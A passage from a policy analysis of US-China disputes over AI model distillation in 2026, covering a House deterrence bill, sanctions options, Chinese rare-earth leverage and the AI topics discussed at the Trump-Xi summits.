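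The compulsory vote seems to cover only companies that officials catch distilling after the first assessment is complete. That could work as a warning, since a company that stopped would escape the vote. But if officials finished the assessment on day 180, they would have only 30 days to detect a new campaign, identify the culprit and vote.

Most of the penalties already exist. Commerce can list a company today, and the president can declare an emergency and freeze its property. The bill adds a deadline for deciding, which might raise the chance that the government acts, but the committee could still vote no and the president could do nothing.

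The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to none on April 22 (Congress Docket, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would require $35 million of spending by 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In June, Huizenga offered the text as an amendment to another House bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). It will lapse in January, like Congress's other unfinished bills.

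A second bipartisan proposal relies on denial and would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help developers counter distillation campaigns, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). Better detection would at least make fake accounts more expensive to run, and China would find it harder to justify retaliating against a guidance document.

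### Retaliation and summits

China can punish the United States in return. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted rare earth exports. Williams writes in *China's theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* that Trump then scaled back the tariffs and dropped other restrictions on Chinese companies. Just Security notes that the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate the heavier rare earths, so it couldn't withstand the export restrictions for long.

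The trade truce of November 2025 shows how governments can bargain away penalties. China agreed to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. A company considering theft could reasonably conclude that its own punishment might be negotiable too.

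Just Security proposes escalating penalties in steps. The government would begin with the Entity List, then sanction individuals and cut companies off from American cloud services, and freeze the companies' property only if they continued. Each step would have conditions for lifting it. This approach would give companies a reason to stop, as the threat of sanctions may have done in 2015. It would also give China time to prepare a response, and American officials would have to follow through at each step for the next threat to be credible.

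Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. With a summit always close, officials have had a reason to postpone anything that might upset it. Fedasiuk reports that in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". Four months later Hansen was still calling for the government to put the laboratories on the Entity List.

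But the administration has still taken some action around the time of summits. It published its advisory on distillation about two weeks before the Washington meeting. It announced the rule on remote use of chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and listed the Megaspeed companies within a week after that meeting. The administration seems willing to accuse Chinese companies and restrict their supplies, but more hesitant to freeze the property of large ones.

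### What the two governments discussed in late 2026

The talks on AI dealt mainly with accidents and military use. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that before the talks began, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks". He then met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week.

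At their September summit in Washington, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to set up a channel for handling incidents. It is unclear which incidents would qualify or what the governments would have to tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The leaders also extended their trade truce by two months (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

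Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The two presidents did not discuss the spying allegations about Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on the day they met, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

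The reported results included neither a new promise not to steal technology nor a revival of the one from 2015. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* had listed chip export controls and China's access to American models among the questions the dialogue needed to address. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over chips was still unresolved after the meeting. Each government may have preferred to avoid a promise not to steal, because it would have required China to discuss accusations it denies, and China would probably have asked for looser chip controls in exchange.
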